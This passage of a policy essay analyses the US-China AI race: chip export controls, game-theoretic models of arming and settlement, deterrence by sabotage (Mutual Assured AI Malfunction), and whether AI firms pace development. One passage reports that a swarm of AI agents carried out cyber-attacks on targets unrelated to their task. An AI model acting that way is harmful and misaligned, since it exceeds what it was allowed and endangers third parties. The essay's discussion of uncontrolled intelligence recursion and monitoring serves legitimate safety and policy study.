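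Rhodium Group compares two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies may rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the American government stops smuggling, restricts renting abroad and withdraws licences to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of America's compute in 2030 as a multiple of China's. The figure in brackets is the share of its budget that the budget model predicts the leader would spend on safety if compute were its whole budget and only advantage.

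| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times (26%) | 3 times (23%) |
| Stricter controls | 17 times (31%) | 5 times (26%) |

Stricter controls widen the compute gap a lot if Chinese production grows slowly, but much less if it grows quickly. Their effect on safety is modest in both cases. A leader with five times its rival's compute already behaves almost as if it had no rival, and even without one it would put only 33% into safety. But the model treats America as one player and ignores ways of catching up that need few chips, such as distillation. A leader that feared these would feel less secure than the table suggests.

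Export controls also cost the leader sales. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) compares the controls to a tax on the companies that America relies on for its lead. Bloomfield and Gordon cite Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls reduced American companies' market value by more than $150 billion. Companies with a smaller market generally invest less in research. During the Cold War, the government could make up for lost exports because it was a major customer and paid for most American research. Its share of research funding fell from 65% in 1960 to 19% in 2024. Bloomfield and Gordon would therefore combine stricter controls with tax credits for the companies that lose sales.

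For AI safety, this objection is weaker than it appears, because chip makers bear most of the losses, while AI developers do most of the safety work on their own models. Bloomfield and Gordon also accept that losing the Chinese market may not reduce output in the short run while chips are scarce. Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion from the 2025 restrictions on its H20 chip, which is less than 1% of what the four largest American builders of data centres expect to invest in 2026.

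Controls on models can hurt a developer more directly. In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models. The order covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States, so Anthropic had to shut the models off worldwide. Access returned after 18 days.

### Whether controls have widened the lead

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. The answer matters here because America's lead in compute and its lead in models have changed in different ways. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the compute gap appeared to be widening, but it put American models "at least several months ahead".

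By the summer, the gap between models looked smaller. Bloomfield and Gordon wrote in July that recent Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few months. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described growing pressure on American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reported Moonshot's claim that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American ones. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap.

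The forecasts changed again after the chip rule of November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Even if that forecast is right, the gap would be shorter than the 12 months at the bottom of Anthropic's target range.

After almost four years of chip controls, America led China by a few months. That narrow lead could mean that the controls don't work, or that China would have caught up or moved ahead without them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls the controls "a major contributor" to America's lead. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to loopholes such as distillation, data centres abroad and smuggling. In one smuggling case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

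Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap can't confirm it. If a wide gap means controls work and a narrow one means they need tightening, no gap could be evidence against them. CSIS gives a reason to expect a delayed effect. It thinks China can gather enough chips to keep up with training runs of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, but will struggle if a leading model needs millions by 2030.

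The November rule offers a better test, because it should hurt Moonshot, which relies on chips abroad, much more than DeepSeek. Researchers could measure how far each company trailed the best American model in mid-2026 and again at the end of 2027, using tests that no laboratory had trained for. If Moonshot fell further behind and DeepSeek didn't, the rule would be the most likely cause.

Two things would complicate this comparison. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, so tighter enforcement of the chip ban might slow it too. American companies also improved their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, which The Business Times gives as another cause of delay. Researchers would therefore need to know how much each laboratory had relied on distillation.

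### Whether a leader has used its lead for safety

Anthropic's announcement in late November 2026 is the clearest example so far of a leading company choosing to slow down. According to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

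A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But the commercial lead Amodei describes is over other companies, most of them American, and he doesn't say that a wider lead over China made the delay possible. The reasons he gave in September for slowing down were that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyber-attacks on targets unrelated to their task. China had been catching up in the months before he wrote. Greater fear of the technology explains his change of mind better than greater security against China, although the chip rule took effect 11 days before the November announcement.

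The announcement also shows how little a company may be willing to give up alone. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. If both companies slow down only once a law binds them equally, the slowdown will be due more to the law than to the lead over China.

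American companies' behavior before DeepSeek's breakthrough counts against the argument. In Amodei's account, three to five of them could make models at or near the frontier at that time, and no Chinese company could. The American companies had the kind of lead that is supposed to let them be cautious, yet they kept racing each other. OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke the promise. Amodei could reply that models were still too weak for extra time to be of much use, but that doesn't explain why a company would abandon research it had considered urgent.

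To prove that a lead improves safety, researchers would have to find that developers slow down more when their lead is wider. They would need to know when each model was ready, when it was released, and what share of compute went to preventing catastrophes. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's and could check these figures. The evaluators could find out, for example, whether the chips freed by the six-week delay went to safety research or to paying customers. If America's lead over China grows in 2027 and the share of compute for safety stays the same, that will be strong evidence that denial has gained time without improving safety.

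## Threatening sabotage without using it

A state that restricts chip exports is already slowing its rival. It could instead maintain the ability to sabotage the rival's AI projects, but not use it as long as the rival stays within limits that both accept. Neither side would then have to carry out its threats, but both would have to pay to maintain the ability to do so.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyse this kind of armed peace by adding a second stage to the guns-and-butter model. In the first stage, each side divides its resources between production and arms. In the second, the two sides try to agree on how to divide their joint output. If they fail, they fight, and the winner takes whatever survives.

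### Why armed rivals settle

In the earlier example, each side puts 50 of its 100 into arms, which leaves a joint output of 100. A fight would destroy a fifth of that, so each side can expect 40 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any division between 60:40 and 40:60 to a fight. They need no court to enforce the division, because a side that received less than 40 would do better to fight.

Rivals can have other reasons to settle. A side that dislikes risk prefers a guaranteed half to a coin toss for everything. Fighting can also leave resources with a side that can't use them well, as when a victor gains territory whose people have fled. A state that captured a rival's data centres but not the engineers who ran them would have the same problem.

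Both sides still pay for arms, because arms determine the terms of the settlement. If they divide output according to their chances of winning, each spends 50 on arms at m = 1, exactly as if it expected to fight. They can do better by giving each side what it could expect from fighting, plus half of what the fight would have destroyed. Part of the division then no longer depends on arms. If φ is the fraction of output that would survive a fight, the best amount of arms for two equal sides with resources R is

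G = φmR / (φm + 1)

The table gives the results for R = 100 and m = 1.

| Output that would survive a fight (φ) | Each side's arms if they settle | Each side's payoff if they settle | Each side's expected payoff if they arm for a fight and have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 | 56 | 40 |
| 50% | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| 20% | 17 | 83 | 10 |

If the two sides settle, they arm less and are better off the more destructive a fight would be. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe work by Anbarci and colleagues, who found that rivals arm less when the rule for dividing the prize depends less on what each could get by fighting. A norm against making threats can therefore help both sides without changing each side's share.

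### When a long future favours fighting

If the loser of a fight never recovers, the winner also avoids having to arm against it later. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that this can make fighting rational even when both sides know all the facts.

In a two-period example, the rivals compete for a prize of 100 now and another 100 later. Both value the future as much as the present, and m = 1. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes and never needs arms again, but the fight destroys 10% of each prize.

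If they settle now, each receives 50. In the second period each receives another 50 but spends 22.5 on arms, for a total of 77.5. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning 90 in each period, worth 90 on average. (Both totals leave out arms for the first period, which the rivals have already bought when they decide.) Fighting is better by 12.5, although with only one period it would be worse, because each would get 45 on average instead of 50.

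In general, fighting pays when

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

where λ is the weight the rivals give to the second period, from 0 to 1. With m and λ both equal to 1, the threshold is 80%. A less decisive contest, with m = 0.5, raises it to 89%, because the rivals would spend less on future arms and so have less to save. A longer future lowers it. If four more periods followed the first on the same terms, the threshold at m = 1 would be 71%, but however many followed, it would never fall below two thirds.

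A binding agreement to give up arms in both periods would earn each side 100, more than it could get by fighting. The rivals in the model can agree on how to divide the current prize, but nobody can enforce a promise about future arms.

This result conflicts with the usual view that rivals cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other. The students who cooperated in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment could not eliminate one another from the game. A long future makes peace more likely if both sides will remain, but makes fighting more likely if one can eliminate the other.

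A side that expects to fall behind for good has even more reason to fight. Suppose the stronger side will take the whole second prize if there is no fight. The weaker side can then expect 50 from settling and 90 from fighting. The stronger side could still prevent a fight by handing over 90 of today's 100. But if it stood to take two later prizes instead of one, the weaker side could expect 135 from fighting, which is more than the stronger side has to give today. A promise to share later prizes would be worthless, because the weaker side could not enforce it.

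Victory may also be temporary. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that the loser disappears, but their model can easily include a chance that the loser recovers in time to bargain over what remains of the second prize. In the example where 90% survives, the expected value of fighting falls from 90 to about 80 if the loser has an even chance of recovering, and to about 70 if it always recovers. Since settling is worth 77.5, fighting is better only if the chance that the loser never recovers is above about 38%.

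### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), proposes a settlement of this kind for *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain sole control of such a system. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying. The paper calls the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

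Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) conclude in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

MAIM would be stable only if states could see one another's projects well enough to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. They would also need to know that their rivals are ready to act, and to share an understanding of how a dispute would escalate, so that a limited act of sabotage does not turn into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building large data centres far from cities and eventually allowing inspections. They expect the stalemate to postpone superintelligence but do not intend it to last for decades.

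Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people. The two may be hard to tell apart, because developers can hand over research to AI one task at a time.

### Whether the threat would deter

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat would stop a determined state. A state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

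Suppose a bid for dominance costs 20 and yields 100 unless sabotage stops it. If a state that holds back gets nothing, sabotage must succeed more than 80% of the time to deter the bid. If the bid would yield 1,000, the figure rises to 98%. The states most convinced that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance are therefore the hardest to deter.

A state is easier to deter when it would lose something by bidding for dominance. If it can earn 30 from ordinary AI by staying within the limits, and would forfeit this by bidding for a prize of 100, sabotage needs to succeed only half the time to deter it. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to threaten the riskiest methods and leave safer ones alone. They add that threats can be useful even when they fail to deter, because a state that presses ahead must spend resources on protecting its project.

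Limits on escalation can also encourage sabotage. In the two-period example, suppose limited sabotage could remove the rival for good and leave 95% of the prizes intact, but might start a war that left only 20%. Fighting is worthwhile when the average share left intact is above 80%, so sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 20%. If clear rules reduced that chance from above 20% to 10%, each act of sabotage would be less dangerous, but both sides would now have reason to commit it. Rules for escalation therefore need to remove the gain from small attacks as well as keep them small.

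### Hidden progress and false alarms

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states could not track one another's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no outward sign. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, whose release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials.

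Better chips and algorithms would make the problem worse over time. If the same model needed a tenth of the chips, a project that once filled a large data centre could fit into an ordinary one or be split among several. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually help verify what such projects are doing, but Arnold replies that the tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

A state could miss a real bid for dominance, or it could see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and analysts flag 90% of the real bids but also 10% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two thirds of the alarms would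 be false.

A state could wait for better evidence, but waiting is dangerous if progress is fast. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Rivals would then have time to check an alarm and talk before acting, whereas with only days or weeks, each might attack early because it expected the other to.

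Hendrycks and Khoja answer the wider objection by arguing that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that rivals could panic or misread each other in any such race. But preparing to sabotage rivals makes these errors more dangerous, because a state with a plan and the means to carry it out can act on a false alarm within hours. MAIM would make the world safer only if better communication prevented more attacks than this readiness caused.

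Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, because American and Chinese AI are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that automated its AI research first could turn those months into an overwhelming lead, in which case today's gap would be a poor guide to the danger.

### How long a lead might last

The long-horizon argument for fighting depends on the loser staying behind. Damage to a data centre wouldn't normally keep its owner behind, since the owner can rebuild. But the delay could let the attacker gain a permanent lead, or stop the victim from gaining one.

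In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulates how such a lead might develop. A leader and a follower compete over 20 years. The leader starts three to 24 months ahead in the quality of its AI, its use across the economy and the hardware to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge narrow the lead.

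In about a fifth of the 4,000 runs, the system was stable and the early lead faded. In about half, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap was also widening, but after 20 years the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average.

A longer head start made the most extreme outcome, the hundredfold gap, more likely, but it hardly changed how often the lead faded. With a three-month advantage, 39% to 46% of runs reached that gap, depending on how quickly investment responded. With 24 months, 58% to 62% did. The length of the head start mattered less than whether a lead in AI quality sped up further progress by itself, as it would if the leader's AI did the research. It did so in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap.

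These figures are not probabilities that a real lead would last, because they depend on a value that Sytsma could not reliably estimate: how strongly AI progress feeds on itself. Each run drew this value at random from a range of −0.3 to 0.5. A positive value means that a lead in AI quality tends to grow on its own. Five eighths of the range is positive, so most runs began with the condition that makes a lasting lead likely. The top of the range also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, which may not stay true for long if its rival is only a few months behind.

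In the simulations, a lasting lead doesn't require extreme assumptions. In 4% of the hundredfold cases, AI progress did not feed on itself. Nearly all of those leads grew because income paid for hardware, which produced more income. But Sytsma writes that such an advantage need not be permanent or let the leader coerce others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the rest.

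A state doesn't need to be sure that a lead would last before it considers an attack. In the two-period example, a 38% chance of a lasting lead was enough when fighting destroyed a tenth of the prizes, but even certainty was not enough when fighting destroyed more than a fifth. An open war between the United States and China could easily destroy more than a fifth, so the long-horizon result is a poor reason for either to start one. It is a more plausible reason for covert sabotage that its planners expect to stay limited.

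Sytsma also uses the RAND simulations to test what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own before starting a strong programme to slow the leader's research and hardware. Where AI progress feeds on itself, this prevents the hundredfold gap in just 12% of cases, compared with 93% where it doesn't. Acting earlier raises the 12% to about 25%. A follower that believes these results has a reason to strike while the gap is small, but it might then act too soon, because that is when it has the least evidence that the lead will last.

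However, the hundredfold gap takes about ten years to appear, even when AI progress speeds up further progress. A follower would have years to improve its own technology or negotiate, although it might not be able to close the gap.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, think it is dangerous to expect that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

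In the two-period model, resilience that only reduces the damage from a fight makes fighting more attractive, because the winner takes more, but resilience that helps the loser recover discourages it, because victory no longer lasts. A state that wants to discourage attacks should therefore prioritize rebuilding quickly after one. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, worry that a rival may see strong protection against sabotage as preparation for a bid for dominance.

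### What deterrence buys for safety

If MAIM worked, it would slow the kind of AI development that many researchers consider the most dangerous. During an intelligence recursion, people would have little control over what AI systems built, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a state's allies would have reason to fear the result. Chip controls slow all AI work in one country, whereas a threat against unsupervised AI research could restrain both sides and leave most other work alone.

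The time gained could be valuable, because at the rate Gan assumes, two years of safety research would cut the later hazard to about 13% of what it would otherwise be. But a threat of sabotage doesn't require anyone to do that research. The threat can also encourage haste, because a state that thinks it can finish before its rivals react has a reason to skip tests.

Deterrence also uses resources that could pay for safety. In the first table above, when a fight would destroy a fifth of their output, the two sides settle, but each still spends 44 out of 100 on arms. If each puts a fifth of the remainder into safety, it spends about 11 on safety, when it would have spent 20 if neither had armed. The real loss would be much smaller, because rivals cannot threaten everything a country produces, but it would be larger for scarce specialists than for money.

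The loss of openness may matter more. If a laboratory reports that its latest model can do most of its own research, safety researchers elsewhere learn what to prepare for, but a rival state also learns that the limit is near and may decide to attack. Arnold expects states to respond with secrecy, and perhaps with false information that makes their AI look weaker than it is. Inspectors could correct such information, but they might also learn enough to copy the project.

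Hendrycks and Khoja believe deterrence would eventually lead to more openness, because states will not accept inspections without a strong reason and fear of sabotage would provide one. A state with nothing to hide could use inspections to show that its data centres are harmless. But a state close to the limit has more reason for secrecy, and its safety problems are the ones other countries most need to know about. Rivals could still share their methods of testing models, which reveal much less about their progress than the results do.

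## What moves a race towards denial or away from it

The budget model, which divides a rival's spending among capability, denial and safety, can't explain when denial begins. Its formula gives a rival that spends nothing on denial no chance of winning, so everyone always spends something. Suppose instead that each rival's strength is

z = xᵐ(1 + cg)ᵈ

where x is spending on capability, g is spending on denial and c measures how well denial works. A rival that spends nothing on denial now keeps the full strength of its capability. The exponents m and d are still the decisiveness of capability and of denial. At d = 1, a rival doubles its odds by spending 1/c on denial.

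### When denial begins

The size of the budget now matters, so call it B. A rival that avoids denial divides B between capability and safety. At the best division, one more unit of either adds (m/2 + b + k)/B to the logarithm of its expected payoff, where b measures how much capability adds to the prize and k how much safety adds to the chance that the prize survives. A small amount of denial adds cd/2 per unit. Denial therefore begins when

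B > (m + 2b + 2k) / (cd)

With the earlier values (m = 1, b = 1/2, k = 1/4) and c = d = 1, the threshold is 2.5.

| Budget | How well denial works (c) | Capability | Denial | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 2 | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Very large | any | 57% | 29% | 14% |

A rival with a small budget gains more from spending on capability and safety than on denial. As its budget grows, the returns on capability and safety diminish, until denial is worth funding too. The capital spending of the four largest American builders of data centres grew by 84% in a year. A rival whose budget grew that fast from 2.4, just below the threshold, would put 12% of its new budget into denial, even if its attitude to the other side hadn't changed. In Amegashie's model, sabotage similarly begins once the prize is large enough.

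Other changes move the threshold too.

| Situation (c = d = 1 unless stated) | Budget at which denial begins |
|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 2.5 |
| Denial works twice as well (c = 2) | 1.25 |
| Capability is more decisive (m = 2) | 3.5 |
| The loser receives half of the winner's prize, whose value depends only on the winner's spending | 4 |
| A side that wins nine times in ten | 8.5 |
| A side that wins one time in ten | 1.8 |

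A leader has little to gain from denial while its lead is safe. If the lead disappears, its threshold for denial falls from 8.5 to 2.5, so a closing gap can start denial without any new grievance. The American chip rule of November 2026 fits this pattern, since it followed a year in which Chinese models came close to American ones. The first chip controls fit less well, because the United States imposed them in 2022, when it was far ahead. The model can explain them only if denial worked unusually well for America. At c = 5, a side that wins nine times in ten would begin denial at 1.7.

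### Chips, minerals and substitutes

Denial works well when a rival needs a *chokepoint*, something it can get from only a few suppliers. America's best chokepoint against China is advanced chips, and China's best against America is refined rare earths.

Substitutes make denial less effective. Garcia Herrero estimates that leading Chinese chips perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100. A Chinese laboratory that replaced each H100 it lost with one of these would lose only 55% to 75% of the computing power that the rule was meant to remove. If c fell in proportion, from 1 to between 0.55 and 0.75, the threshold would rise from 2.5 to between 3.3 and 4.5. China can't yet make enough chips for such a swap, so the true change is smaller. More efficient training methods have a similar effect, because a laboratory that needs fewer chips loses less when it can't buy them.

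A government that uses a chokepoint also gives its rival a reason to find substitutes. American controls encourage Chinese companies to buy local chips, and Chinese controls encourage carmakers to pay for rare earths refined elsewhere. A government may therefore save its best chokepoint for a crisis. But if it expects substitutes to arrive anyway, it has a reason to use the chokepoint before they do.

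### The export controls of 2025

In 2025, the United States and China each used its own chokepoint against the other.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2 | The United States announces steep new tariffs on most of its trading partners, including China. |
| April 4 | China requires export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. |
| Mid-April | The United States requires a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. |
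| May 12 | After talks in Geneva, both sides agree to cut tariffs for 90 days. |
| Late May | The United States restricts sales to China of software for designing chips. |
| June and July | After talks in London, the United States restores the software sales and says it will allow the H20 again. |
| September 29 | The United States extends its trade blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more. |
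| October 9 | China adds five rare earths to its controls and claims authority over some foreign goods that contain Chinese ones. |
| October 10 | President Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software. |
| October 30 | Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in South Korea and agree to a truce. |

Under the truce, the United States suspended its September rule for a year and China suspended its October rules. Both kept many of their earlier restrictions, including America's controls on the most advanced chips and China's licensing requirements from April.

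The timing suggests retaliation, but China probably had the April measures ready and timed their release in response to the tariffs. Neither government could have written detailed export rules in two days, and China had already begun to require licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023. The exchange also began with a dispute over trade in general, so it isn't a pure case of rivalry over AI.

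Retaliation lowers the gain from denial. If a rival's response cancels a fraction ρ of the advantage, the threshold in the model becomes 2.5/(1 − ρ), ignoring what the rival loses by responding. If China can cancel half of America's advantage, America's threshold doubles to 5. If China can cancel all of it, denial isn't worthwhile for America at any budget. The truce fits this account, because both governments gave up their newest measures once each had seen what the other could do.

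But the prospect of retaliation restrains a government only if it believes the retaliation will come and will hurt. The chip rule of November 2026 took effect 52 days before the truce ends on January 10, 2027. Washington must have expected China to respond weakly, or thought the rule was worth the retaliation. Restrictions on rare earths also mainly hurt makers of cars, motors and weapons, so the American AI companies that gain from a chip rule may suffer little from China's response.

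### When racing stops paying

A race can also move away from denial because rivals decide to slow down together. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and try to explain why coordination is hard. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

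In the later paper, each firm can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed below that maximum. There is no danger while safety knowledge keeps up with the more advanced firm. Once that firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm *paces* if it advances only as fast as safety knowledge does.

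Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50%, a year of the same by its rival lowers it at a rate of 45%, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half-year of progress per year, and its profit grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster. If one firm races while its rival's speed stays the same, its profit grows 25 points a year faster. When the hazard is constant outside the safe range, these two figures are the thresholds that determine the outcome.

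| Hazard per year outside the safe range | Result for two level firms |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Pacing can't last, because both firms do better by racing |
| Between 2.5% and 25% | Both may pace or both may race |
| Above 25% | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each still races if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that will always race earns only 1.5% less by slowing down for a while than by racing at once. If the same rival would start pacing after catching up, the leader would earn more by slowing down. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements in January would put their companies in this middle range.

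Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less by pacing. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of full speed, the two limits would fall to 1% and 10%. A hazard of 15%, which otherwise allows either outcome, would then rule out endless racing. But even when the hazard is high, the leader races if safety knowledge has fallen so far behind that waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

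In the pacing equilibrium, the leader also has to give up its lead by waiting while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. That is almost the opposite of the plan to deny China chips so that America can slow down and stay ahead. If the same reasoning holds for states, which Fudenberg and Koh consider possible, a rival may join in restraint only if it expects to catch up.

### Hidden progress

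AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a competitor can't immediately see whether a company is pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if its rival finds out and starts racing.

With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10% a year, the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which firms will still pace.

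| Hazard per year outside the safe range | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |

The more a firm fears the disaster, the less it gains from cheating and the more secrecy the agreement can hold under. Above 25%, pacing holds however long the lag, while below 2.5% it fails even with no lag.

Outside evaluators could shorten the lag between a breach and its discovery. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests placing an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, inside each company to track its unreleased work. Competitors would then learn about a breach before the new model reached the market. *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, found that information could make a race more dangerous, because teams that knew they were level cut safety more. But those teams chose their level of safety once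 and couldn't respond to what they saw. Firms that can respond may use the same information to keep an agreement.

Denial works against an agreement on a common pace, because a laboratory that fears export controls or sabotage has a reason for secrecy. A government that tries to slow its rival would therefore weaken its own efforts to reach such an agreement.

### Trust and detection

*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing a stronger system rather than from using an existing one. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where going further alone isn't worth the risk. The first firm to stop knows its rival will follow, because a firm racing alone would stop at that point anyway.

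An endless race can still be an equilibrium if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, but sometimes only if they are very slow. If the figures in the paper's main example are read as annual rates, they imply a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. In that case, an endless race is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped.

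Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each rival may be one that never stops, whatever the other does. If detection takes two years on average, their formulas give these results for the same example.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may both stop on an agreed date, or may race forever |
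| Above 17% | Stopping first can pay, so an endless race becomes less likely |

If there is a 50% chance that the rival is willing to stop, two willing firms race forever at most about 4% of the time. These requirements look easy to meet only because the example is so dangerous. Firms need more trust in each other when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme. If the chance of disaster fell from 63% to 45% a year, they would need at least a 38% chance that the rival was willing to stop.

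Faster detection can also make a race more likely. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 9% chance (odds of 1 to 10) that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes more than 22 months, willing firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between eight and 22 months, they always race, because each prefers to carry on past the date until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than eight months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival soon follows. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is low, while a large one would help.

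A firm gains less by stopping if the strongest existing system remains dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm then stops only if the proportional gain in profit from going further is less than the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. If the discount rate is 5% and the hazard rises by one percentage point for each year of progress, a firm facing a 5% hazard stops if another year would raise its profit by less than 10%. At a hazard of 20%, it stops only if the gain is below 4%, because it already has less to lose. Waiting for the danger to become obvious could therefore make restraint harder.

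### A disaster that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, concludes that in a race already under way, even the risk of an enormous shared catastrophe does not make rivals wait. Suppose a working AGI is worth 30 to the state that deploys it and nothing to the other, and deploying it lowers the deployer's payoff by 10. With probability 80% the system is safe, and otherwise it causes a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 100. The leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the follower's is −20, so both expect to lose, but leading is better by 14.

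If the disaster cost 1,000 instead, the leader could expect −186 and the follower −200. Leading would still be better by 14, because the cost of disaster is the same for both. The paper calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the *suicide region*. In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when a disaster costs 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when it costs 1,000.

The result depends on the assumption that a state's restraint changes neither what its rival does nor how dangerous the winning system is. The leader chooses between deploying and letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. It can't choose an outcome where nobody deploys, which would give it a payoff of zero.

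Suppose instead that there is some chance the rival waits if the leader does. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the leader should wait when that chance is above 70%. If the loss would be 1,000, a 7% chance is enough. A bigger disaster is therefore a much stronger reason to wait, and its size stops mattering only if the rival is certain to go ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can respond to the other, so danger can deter both.

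Neither assumption is right for every stage of a race. The paper describes its case as a race under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default". That may suit the last days before two hostile states deploy, but it suits the earlier years much less, when each side can watch the other and change course. Altman, Hassabis and Musk's support for Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 also counts against the idea that companies treat each other's speed as fixed, although expressing support committed them to little.

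Confidence in one's own safety work makes the suicide region worse. If the leader thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%, a possible loss of 100 in a disaster adds 10 to the value of going first, and a possible loss of 1,000 adds 100. The people most worried about a catastrophe may then have the most reason to hurry. A smaller gap between the winner's and follower's prizes has the opposite effect. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, the lowest prize worth racing for would double from 12.5 to 25, and if the two shared it equally, neither would have a reason to go first.

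### A lead can make the laggard harder to stop

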